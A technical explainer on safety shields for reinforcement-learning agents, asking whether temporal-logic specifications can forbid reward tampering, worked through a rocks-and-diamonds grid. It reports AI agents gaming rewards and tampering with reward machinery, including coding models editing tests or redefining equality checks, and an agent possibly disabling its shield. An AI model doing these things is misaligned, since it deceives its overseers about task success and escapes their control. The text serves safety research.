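# Formal shields and reward tampering: what temporal-logic safety specifications can and cannot protect

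## What a shield does and what protecting reward would mean

A shield is a program that monitors a learning agent and blocks actions that could break a stated safety requirement. Its builders write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing which events may follow which, and derive the shield from that requirement and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. As long as the model is right, the requirement holds both during and after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from earlier work on reactive systems (programs that respond continually to inputs) and adapted it to learning agents in two ways. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent replaces any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. Both are designed to interfere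 as little as possible.

A shield's usual requirements are meant to prevent mishaps, such as a drone hitting a building or a water tank running too low. But the agent also learns to maximise a reward, a number that some process computes. If the agent can alter that computation or its inputs, it can score well without doing its job. Researchers call this reward tampering, and it raises the question of whether a shield could forbid tampering as it forbids a collision.

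### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes this process in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each discrete time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. In many problems the agent sees only part of the state, called its observation. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

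One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. The robot earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the mathematical model of the loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that each state must contain all the information about the past that affects the future.

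In this model, reward always comes from outside the agent. The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. It includes the computation of reward, even when this happens inside the robot's own body, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary marks only the limit of the agent's control, so the agent may still know exactly how its reward works.

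That is a stipulation about how to set up the problem, and a real machine may not satisfy it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call it the secure feedback assumption and argue that it fails for embedded agents, which are part of the same physical world as the things that produce their reward. They built a simulated 3D world without the assumption. In one version, the agent's task is to collect apples, and the only record of its current reward is the distance along one axis between two blocks in the scene, a base block and an offset block. If the agent pushes either block, its reward reading changes. Pushing the offset block corrupts the reading only until the program next writes a value. Pushing the base block corrupts it permanently, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

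### Traces and temporal logic

A trace, or run, is the sequence of observations and actions in one execution. To reason about traces, a designer first chooses some simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the door is open". A formula of linear temporal logic then divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Besides the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if", the logic has four main temporal operators:

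- X a (next): a is true at the next step.
- G a (always): a is true now and at every later step.
- F a (eventually): a is true now or at some later step.
- a U b (until): b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that.

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the game of Pac-Man as their example. The formula is

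G(¬ghost) ∧ F(food)

where "ghost" is true when Pac-Man and the ghost occupy the same position, "food" is true when Pac-Man picks up the food, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words: never meet the ghost, and at some point get the food.

A run can break this formula in two ways. If Pac-Man meets the ghost at step 12, anyone who has watched the first twelve steps knows that the run has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If Pac-Man dodges the ghost forever and never eats, the run also fails, but no observer can ever point to the step at which it failed, because at every step Pac-Man might still have eaten later.

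The "ghost" half of the formula is a safety property and the "food" half is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the usual definitions of these terms, treating a property P as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a U b ("a until b") combines the safety property that a does not fail before b arrives with the liveness property that b eventually arrives.

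The everyday meaning of "safe" is a poor guide to whether a property counts as safety or liveness. The overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because someone timing the drone can tell at minute 30 if it has failed. Without the deadline, the same requirement is a liveness property.

Shields mostly enforce safety properties because a safety violation, by definition, happens at an identifiable point, so the shield can block any action that would make it unavoidable. Liveness violations have no such point, so a shield that forces the drone to deliver its parcel may be intervening too early, since the drone might have delivered it unaided a minute later. A shield can still help a little, for example by stopping the drone from draining the battery it needs for the trip, but it then relies on the agent to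 make the delivery.

### Tampering and gaming

Explaining what it means to protect reward requires a distinction that the ordinary MDP does not make. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the number the designers would give for what the agent has done. An implemented reward function, usually a computer program, computes the observed reward from some source of information about the world. Something can go wrong with the function or with its source of information, or the designers may have written the function incorrectly to begin with.

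Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. In one version, the rewards for a rock and for a diamond are set by two floor tiles, each of which flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The program initially rewards rocks by mistake, and corrects itself if the agent walks past a tile that represents the user. An agent that maximises observed reward instead sets both numbers to +1 and then collects everything. This is reward function tampering, which is improper influence by the agent on the implemented reward function or on its training. Because the definition includes training, an agent that merely walked around the user, so that the correction never came, would be tampering as well.

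Input tampering corrupts a program's inputs without changing the program itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of their grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

An agent can game its reward without interfering with anything. The reward program runs as written on accurate information, but it rewards the wrong thing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) retells the standard example, a boat-racing game that gave reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

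Language models do similar things in toy settings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models text versions of some well-known test grids without stating the goal, and recorded both the reward shown to the model and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. On a boat-race grid, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and straight back off it instead of going round the track. It averaged 9.43 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed proper laps, averaged 24.07. On a tomato-watering grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 observed and only 3.41 hidden. Çağatan and Zhao read this gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, which would be input tampering, though the two averages cannot establish how the model got its points. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures.

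These categories overlap in practice. Everitt and colleagues themselves class input tampering as a kind of gaming, since a reward function that a doctored picture can fool is in a sense badly written. The categories are even harder to separate for coding agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. Many coding benchmarks compute the score by running tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, so the agent has had access to the code that grades it. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass tasks that no honest solution can pass. Some edit the tests, which is reward function tampering. Some write code that special-cases the tested inputs, which is gaming. Others redefine the comparison operator so that a test's equality check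 returns true, even though the test file is unchanged. Whether that is reward function tampering depends on how much of the code one counts as part of the reward function.

### The question

Reward-channel integrity is the requirement that an agent's actions affect its reward only through the task, not through the system that measures the reward. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, events and rewards with arrows for causal influence. The path that designers want runs from the agent's action to the state of the task and then to the reward. Other paths reach the reward through the settings of the implemented reward function, or through the link between the world and what the function observes. Integrity requires that the agent's actions have no improper effect along these other paths. For example, an agent can earn reward by pushing a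 diamond into the goal area without violating integrity, but it violates integrity if it steps on a tile that sets the value of a diamond.

The requirement must specify which changes to the reward machinery are improper, because some are legitimate. In the grid, visiting the user changes the reward function, and the designers want that visit to happen. The requirement does not cover gaming. The circling boat earned all its points under the scoring its designers had chosen, so a shield that enforced integrity perfectly would have let it circle.

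The question is whether reward-channel integrity can be written as a safety property over a model that a shield can use. This would require a model whose states include the reward machinery, a formula whose every violation shows in a finite prefix of a single trace, and a shield that can tell which state the system is in while the agent is running. The attempt may fail in four places.

A shield relies on a model of the environment, and an ordinary MDP does not mark any part of the state as "the reward function". Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine from such a model alone whether reward function tampering has occurred. The designer has to specify which parts of the state represent the reward function and identify every way the agent could reach them. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

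The logic may also be too weak to express the requirement. A safety property can be checked on each trace separately, but "only through the task" depends on what the reward would have been if the agent had acted differently. Checking that may require comparing several traces, which would make the requirement a hyperproperty.

A shield also depends on its sensors. It can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Input tampering makes this problem worse than an ordinary sensor fault does. If the same camera feeds both the reward function and the shield, a picture stuck to the lens gives both of them false input.

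Finally, Alshiekh and colleagues' set-up has a clear boundary between the agent and the shield, which is easy to maintain in a simulated grid. An embedded agent's shield, however, is another program on a computer, so an agent that can reach its reward function may be able to reach its shield too.

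## Computing a shield from a specification and a model

Most of the work of building a shield happens before the agent first acts. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the formula and the model into a game, solve the game, and read the allowed actions off the solution. Their hot-water tank example is small enough to follow in full.

The tank holds 100 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The agent controls only the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is shut. To limit wear, the agent must wait at least three seconds after opening or shutting the valve before changing it again. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent's task is to keep the heater's energy use low. That energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent must discover.

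### From the formula to an automaton

The tank's specification has four parts, joined by "and":

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The conditions on the level rule out running dry and overflowing. The conditions on the valve require that once it opens or shuts, it stays open or shut for two more steps.

A program then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a run one step at a time and moves between states by a fixed rule. Some states are marked safe, and a run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton never leaves them. For the Pac-Man requirement G(¬ghost), Goodall and colleagues need only two states, one for "no ghost so far" and one for "has met the ghost", and the automaton can't return from the second to the first. The tank requirement needs more states,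 because whether the agent may shut the valve depends on how recently the agent opened it. The current state records everything about the past that the specification depends on, so the shield does not have to store the whole run.

### The observer function and the abstraction

The automaton can recognise a bad run, but avoiding one also requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. The real environment may have infinitely many states, so the designer chooses a finite set of labels L and an observer function f: S → L, which assigns a label to every real state. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving experiment, the real state was the car's position and heading on a 480-by-480-pixel map, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In their experiment with the submarine game Seaquest, the agent received only screen images, while the shield's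 inputs (depth, oxygen and number of divers aboard) came directly from the simulator's internal state. A shield for a physical submarine would have to get these values from instruments.

The abstraction is another automaton, which reads pairs of actions and labels and contains no probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning it allows every run the real environment can produce, once f has turned the states into labels. It may also allow runs that never happen. For the tank, it records that the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres a second with the valve open and by between −1 and 0 with the valve shut.

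The construction doesn't use reward either. The underlying Markov decision process has a reward function, but the shield's alphabet is A × L, which consists of pairs of actions and labels. The tank's shield would be the same if the designers rewarded the agent for wasting energy.

Designers usually consider leaving reward out an advantage because it makes the model smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) applies shields to Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating dots. A full model has to record which dots remain, and for one maze it has about 10^50 states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield's model can omit them, which reduces the number of states to about 10^12.

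The omission is a problem for someone who wants to protect reward. If the observer function gives the same label to a normal state and to a state in which the agent has rewritten the reward program, and the same sequence of actions and labels can lead to both, then no shield over those labels can distinguish the two states. But the designer chooses the labels and could include some that describe the reward program. Adding them need not bring back all 10^50 states, because the dots earn reward but are not part of the program that computes it.

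### Solving the game

The next step combines the two automata into a safety game between an environment player, who picks the next label, and a system player, who picks the next action. A state of the game is a pair (q, q_M), where q is the state of the specification automaton and q_M the state of the abstraction. After each pair of moves, both automata advance. The system player wins if every state in the play belongs to the set

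F_game = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

where Q and Q_M are the automata's sets of states and F and F_M are their safe states. In words, either the specification still holds or the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. The system player wins in that last case because the shield only has to work where its model is right. If all the error states count as one state, and all the states where the environment has broken the abstraction count as another, the tank's game has 602 states.

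The winning region W is the set of states from which the system player can stay safe forever, whatever the environment player does. To find W, the algorithm works backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment player can force a move into the set. When there are no more states to add, the states outside the set are W. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

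The shield follows directly from W. In game state g, after label l, it allows the actions

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ is the game's transition rule. While the agent is running, the shield only has to keep track of the current game state and look up this set.

Most of the tank's 602 states are winning. In a losing state, the agent can no longer be sure of preventing the tank from overflowing or running dry, though neither may have happened yet. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, it must leave it open for three seconds. With 2 litres a second coming in and nothing going out, the level reaches 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Shutting the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so when the water runs low the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The solver derived the limits of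 93 and 4 litres, which are not in the specification, from the levels the tank could later reach.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second. They then trained agents with two standard learning algorithms. All the agents found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

### The two guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields, which amount to the following theorems.

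**Correctness.** Assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, the abstraction is conservative for it under the observer function f, and the game starts in W. Then every run of the agent, shield and environment together satisfies the specification, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

The algorithm constructs W so that from any state in W, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads back into W. A run that starts in W and uses only allowed actions therefore never leaves it, assuming the environment doesn't break the abstraction. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learns or what it is trying to achieve, so the theorem covers even an agent that is actively looking for a violation, as long as the agent can affect the world only through the actions that the shield filters.

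Under the same assumptions, the shield also has the **minimum interference** property. If it blocks an action after some finite run, then there is a Markov decision process, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking that action creates a non-zero probability of violating the specification, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The process in this theorem need not be the real environment. The proof constructs one in which every response the abstraction allows has some chance of happening. "Minimum" is therefore relative to the model, and a crude model can make a shield block many harmless actions without contradicting the theorem. If a designer doesn't know which actions could reach the reward program and writes a model in which almost any of them might, the resulting shield would prevent the agent from doing almost anything, even though it would be correct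 and minimally interfering.

### Listing safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A pre-shield, which lists the safe actions in advance, has the same effect as deleting the unsafe actions from the environment. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes still converge, provided the learner can observe the shield's state where that matters. The algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, and some common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept one.

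A post-shield, which overwrites any choice that would leave W, works with any agent, even one that has finished training, and the agent need not know that it is there. The difficulty is what the agent should learn from an overwritten action. If the agent proposes action a and the shield executes a′ instead, the environment's reward is for a′. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring a:

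- The learner gives a a penalty. It then tends to stop proposing a, but there is no guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe proposals.
- The learner gives a the reward that a′ earned. Unsafe proposals may then become part of an optimal policy, which does no harm while the shield keeps converting them into safe actions.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends attaching the reward to the action the shield executed.

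The choice affects how well agents learn. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Some versions proposed one action at a time, and others proposed a ranked list of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

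Penalizing the agent when the shield intervenes also matters for reward tampering, because it makes the shield part of the process that determines the reward. The agent can then gain by avoiding interventions, and disabling the shield would avoid them as effectively as behaving safely.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes further drawbacks of overwriting. The substitute action may be safe but bad for the task. The agent can also oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck there and never finish. The paper's shield looks several steps ahead to check whether the agent's policy will become unsafe. If so, it simulates those steps with its corrections included and uses the results to choose a better safe alternative.

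### Allowing some risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This is too strict in many environments. If a gust of wind could blow a drone into a building at any moment, there may be no winning region.

Jansen and colleagues therefore introduced probabilistic shields. For each action a, they compute val(a), the probability of a later violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. Their shield allows a only if δ · val(a) is no greater than the lowest val of any available action, for some δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0.

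*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed risk threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. The shield allows an action if the agent could then keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below ε. The horizon matters because anything with a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so without a horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one.

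The overview demonstrates this with a delivery drone flying between buildings. In each grid cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The horizon was 20 steps, and the thresholds ε were 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With ε = 0, the drone flew the long way round a building and ended up with a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. These two drones also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the one with ε = 0.

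However, ε does not limit the total risk over a run. In the overview's example, the agent can take a risky action B once in four steps without exceeding a limit of 0.1. At each step, the shield calculates risk as if the agent will be careful from then on, so it allows B. The agent can therefore take B every time and exceed the limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested shields on a power-management task with a 1% limit on the probability of failure. An agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% probability of failure. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield blocked none of this agent's actions, so the probability did not change. One of Heck and colleagues' own shields, which uses the history of the run, reduced it to 1% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices. Goodall and colleagues describe another method that limits total risk,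 in which the agent starts with a risk budget and the shield blocks any action that would exceed what is left.

When the requirement is that a bad state is never reached, a single shield can make every policy safe without changing any policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is not always possible once the designer accepts some risk. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

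Their proof for a limit of 0.5 uses a coin flip that sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, each with a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room dies with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that would choose it in both dies for certain. Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable agent that would have chosen the safe action in room 2. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room 2 to keep the risk within the limit, and so it interferes with an acceptable agent that would have chosen the safe action in room 1. The shield observes only one path, but whether the agent is within the limit also depends on what it would have done on the other. A similar difficulty arises for reward-channel integrity.

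### How large a model the tools can handle

The formula and the environment both add to the computation required. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) notes that for some common kinds of task formula, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the product. In the robot planning tasks the paper considers, where the task automaton is learned and usually small, the main computational burden comes from the model of the environment, especially when it contains several other agents.

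*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says the best methods can handle billions of states, but the reported size of a model can be much larger than what was analysed at once. Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man model had 10^12 states, which they handled by running many small calculations on models of about a million states each. They looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately, and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. Their largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 such calculations and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

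Looking only ten steps ahead also limited what the shield could do. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games because ten steps of warning was too little to avoid being surrounded by ghosts.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on models with 15 to about 87,000 states. Even the slowest shield could check at least 700 actions a second, so shielding adds little delay while the agent is running.

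*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield from a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and attaches it to a standard training environment. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones. TempestPy is currently limited to small state spaces because it enumerates the model's states one by one. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states compactly.

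TempestPy's companion library writes the model automatically for a family of simple grid worlds. For other environments, the designer must supply both the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, as Alshiekh and colleagues' observer function does.

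## Putting the reward function into the model and forbidding changes to it

A shield can forbid only what its model represents, and the models described so far, of water tanks, ghosts and drones, had no reward function that the agent could change. Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds model has one, and its grid is small enough that a reader can write the formulas, work out the shield's decisions and check the result by hand.

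### A reward function with settings

Everitt and colleagues call their model a Markov decision process with a modifiable implemented reward function. It adds four things to the ordinary kind:

- Θ\*, the parameters of the intended reward function.
- Θₜ, the parameters of the implemented reward function at step t.
- An update rule P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ\*, Sₜ, Aₜ), which gives the probability of each new setting of the implemented parameters, given the old setting, the intended one, the state and the agent's action.
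- A set of state-action pairs, representing the conditions under which the designers trust the implemented function.

The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). They differ only in their parameters, so the agent receives the reward the designers intended whenever Θₜ equals Θ\*.

The intended parameters appear in the update rule because a user who knows what is wanted may correct the implemented ones. The same rule covers changes that the agent makes for its own benefit. It gives only the probability of each change, so the trusted conditions have to distinguish the user's corrections from the agent's self-serving changes. Typically they require the agent to leave alone the reward function's source code and any feedback that trains it. The designers hope that if these conditions hold, the implemented function will eventually match the intended one. An agent tampers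 if it influences the implemented function by making one of the conditions fail.

An ordinary Markov decision process does not record this information. One can describe the same world as an ordinary process by treating the parameters θ as part of the state. Each state is then a pair (s, θ) with reward R(s; θ), and this reward function never changes. In this process, an agent that alters θ to get more reward is simply performing well.

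In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an earlier version of the grid with mechanics taken from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which some of the rules are words on the board that the player can push around. Changing the rules is part of the puzzle, but in the grid it is tampering. A puzzle and a grid could have identical states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so no definition that uses only those four things can distinguish tampering from fair play.

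### Rocks and diamonds

The 2021 version of the grid looks like this, with letters and numbers added to name the cells:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | agent | wall | goal | goal |
| 2 | | user | | goal | goal |
| 3 | | | diamond | rock | |
| 4 | rock tile | | | | rock |
| 5 | diamond tile | | | | |

The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes an object by walking into it. At every step it receives

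Rₜ = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1, but the implemented function starts with these values swapped. As before, each tile flips the sign of its parameter, and a visit to the user corrects both. The trusted conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

An honest agent visits the user, pushes the diamond into the goal area and leaves the rocks outside. It then earns 1 per step by either measure.

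A tampering agent can get a higher observed reward by leaving its starting cell to the left, which avoids the user, and stepping once on the diamond tile. Rocks already add +1 to the observed reward, so after this step both rocks and diamonds do. With the diamond and both rocks in the goal area, the observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The designers would have preferred an agent that did nothing, since its intended reward would be 0.

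DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, includes a version with no user, in which both parameters start out correct. One automated test plays a fixed sequence of moves that puts a rock and a diamond in the goal area, and the visible rewards add up to 3. Another test adds a detour over the rock tile before the same moves, and the visible rewards add up to 13. The hidden score, which always uses the intended parameters, is 3 in both tests. The extra 10 points would be explained by the rock spending five steps in the goal area, each worth +1 instead of −1.

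Everitt and colleagues report that in the word-pushing version, a standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned, without help, that it could get more reward by tampering.

### From trusted conditions to formulas

Any set of trusted state-action pairs translates directly into temporal logic. Let "trusted" be true at a step if that step's state and action form a pair in the set. The requirement is then

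G(trusted)

This is a safety property, because the first untrusted pair violates it and nothing later can undo the violation. So given the model and the trusted set, a designer can always express "no reward function tampering", in Everitt and colleagues' sense, as a property that a shield can enforce. The formula is slightly stricter than their definition, since it also forbids breaking a condition when doing so has no effect on the reward function.

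For the parameter tiles, let "tile" be true when the agent is standing on either of them. The tile formula is

G(¬tile)

The condition about the user depends on the agent's history. Walking down column A is suspicious unless the agent has already visited the user, and a state that records only current positions doesn't show whether it has. A temporal formula can express this condition because its automaton records the visit.

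The formula can also be more lenient than "do not walk around the user". As long as the goal area is empty, the observed and intended rewards are both 0, whatever the parameters are. The agent may therefore wander anywhere it likes, provided it pushes nothing into the goal area before visiting the user. Let "goal" be true when there is an object in the goal area and "user" when the agent is on the user's cell. The user formula is

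(¬goal U user) ∨ G(¬goal)

The formula means that the goal area stays empty either until the agent visits the user or forever. Logicians abbreviate this as ¬goal W user, where W stands for "weak until". It is a safety property too, because any run that violates it has a first step at which an object is in the goal area and the agent has not yet visited the user, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

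A run satisfies both formulas exactly when no such moment occurs, so their conjunction is also a safety property. Its automaton needs only three states: "not yet visited", "visited" and "violated".

### What the shield blocks

The grid has 24 cells that the agent or an object can occupy. There are at most 24 × 23 × 231 = 127,512 ways to place the agent, the diamond and the two interchangeable rocks, and the automaton's two safe states double that to about 255,000. The two parameters do not appear in the tile and user formulas, but including their values would multiply the total by four, to about a million. Either count is far below the 10^50 states of the full Pac-Man model.

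Unlike the tank, the grid has no states that are already lost before anything has gone wrong. After any safe move, the agent can go back to the cell it has just left, which is empty and is not a parameter tile. (At the start, it can step down to the user.) Every state in which no violation has occurred is therefore in the winning region, and the shield only has to look one move ahead. It blocks five moves:

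| Agent's cell | Move | When the shield blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | down, onto the rock tile | always |
| B4 | left, onto the rock tile | always |
| B5 | left, onto the diamond tile | always |
| D4 | up, with an object on D3 | until the agent has visited the user |
| E4 | up, with an object on E3 | until the agent has visited the user |

The only other way to get an object into the goal area is to push it right from C2, which requires the agent to stand on B2, the user's cell.

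With this shield, the observed reward equals the intended reward at every step of every run. Before the agent visits the user, the goal area is empty and both rewards are 0. The visit sets the parameters to their intended values, and the agent can never step on a tile that would change them back. This is stronger than showing that the best policy does not tamper with the reward, because even a half-trained agent gets accurate feedback on whatever it tries.

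The policy that remains optimal is the one the designers wanted. From its starting cell, the agent walks down over the user's cell to B4 and right to C4. It then pushes the diamond up to C2, walks back to B2, and pushes the diamond right into the goal area. This takes eight moves, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step. Visiting the user adds no moves, because the user is on the shortest route.

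After the visit, the shield lets the agent push rocks into the goal area. This is poor task performance but not tampering, and the corrected reward function deducts a point for it at every step. The shield does not remove the agent's incentive to tamper, because flipping the rock tile would still raise the attainable reward from 1 to 3.

### Getting the specification slightly wrong

The two formulas depend on each other. The table below gives the best long-run policy, by observed reward, under each requirement.

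| Requirement enforced | Best policy by observed reward | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | flip the diamond tile, bring in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Tile formula only | avoid the user, bring in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| User formula only | visit the user, flip the rock tile, bring in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Both formulas | visit the user, bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
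| Parameters never change | avoid the user, bring in both rocks | 2 | −2 |

The tile formula alone gives a worse result than no shield. It blocks the higher-reward form of tampering, so the agent avoids correction instead, which the designers like even less. In DeepMind's version, where the parameters start out correct and there is no user to avoid, the tile formula would be enough.

Requiring that the parameters never change is perhaps the most natural reading of "protect the reward function", but it is just as bad because it also forbids the user's correction. The shield therefore keeps the agent away from the user, which makes the mistake permanent. If the user could walk up to the agent and correct it uninvited, no such shield would exist. The environment player could force a change whatever the agent did, so the safety game would have no winning region.

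A better formula about changes allows those with an acceptable cause. Let "change" be true when the last move altered a parameter:

G(change → user)

In this grid, the formula leads to the same decisions about the tiles as G(¬tile), but it refers directly to what the designers want to protect instead of listing the places from which the agent can reach it. If pushing a rock onto a tile also flipped the parameter, the tile formula would allow the push, while the formula about changes would forbid it, as long as the update rule included that effect. Neither formula would prevent tampering by a route missing from the update rule. The formula about changes would also carry over to the word-pushing version, where the agent tampers by pushing a word and never has to stand on a tile. It still needs the user formula beside it, because an agent can avoid being corrected without changing anything.

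### Making the agent visit the user

A designer might prefer to require the visit outright with F(user), which means "eventually visit the user". This is a liveness property, so the shield can never block a particular move as the violation.

The user formula provides most of the benefit without the difficulty. It is the safety part of the ordinary "until" requirement, ¬goal U user, whose liveness part is F(user). An agent that wanders forever and leaves the goal area empty satisfies the formula but earns no reward, so an agent that learns to maximise reward has an incentive to visit the user.

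That only works if the formula blocks every worthwhile source of reward until the visit. If the faulty reward function also gave a point per step for standing in column A, the agent could keep collecting those points and never be corrected. The modeller would have to find such rewards and block them until the visit as well.

Another option is to add a deadline, like the drone's 30 minutes. Suppose the agent must visit the user within four moves. After going left to A1 and down to A2, it has two moves remaining and is one step from the user. The shield blocks going back up to A1 or down to A3, because either would put the agent two steps from the user with only one move remaining. The agent may step right onto the user's cell, or waste a move by walking into the edge of the grid, after which stepping right is the only move allowed.

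The deadline version depends on the user being in the office. The user is part of the environment, so if the model allows them to stay away past the deadline, no shield can guarantee the visit. The user formula still works in that case, but it makes the agent wait, which may be a problem if the user is away for long.

### What counts as the reward function

In the grid, the reward function is two numbers on the floor, and only one editor is authorised to change them. A modeller who applies the method to a real system has to decide what counts as the reward function and who or what is authorised to change it, and the proof applies to the system only if those decisions are right.

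The modeller has to decide which code and memory to include. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. An agent could in principle use it to set its own score. The reward machinery then includes whatever memory the bug exposes, and the tampering action is a sequence of moves that may each be harmless. Forbidding that sequence is still a safety property, since an automaton can track how much of it the agent has completed. The shield can then block the last step, but only if the modeller knows about the bug.

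A learned reward model may have billions of parameters, and no shield could enumerate their values. To forbid unauthorised changes, though, the shield needs only one label that is true when the parameters differ from the last authorised version. A program can compute that label by comparing a fingerprint of the parameter file with a stored one. The shield's model can then leave out what the reward function computes, just as Jansen and colleagues' model left out the dots in Pac-Man.

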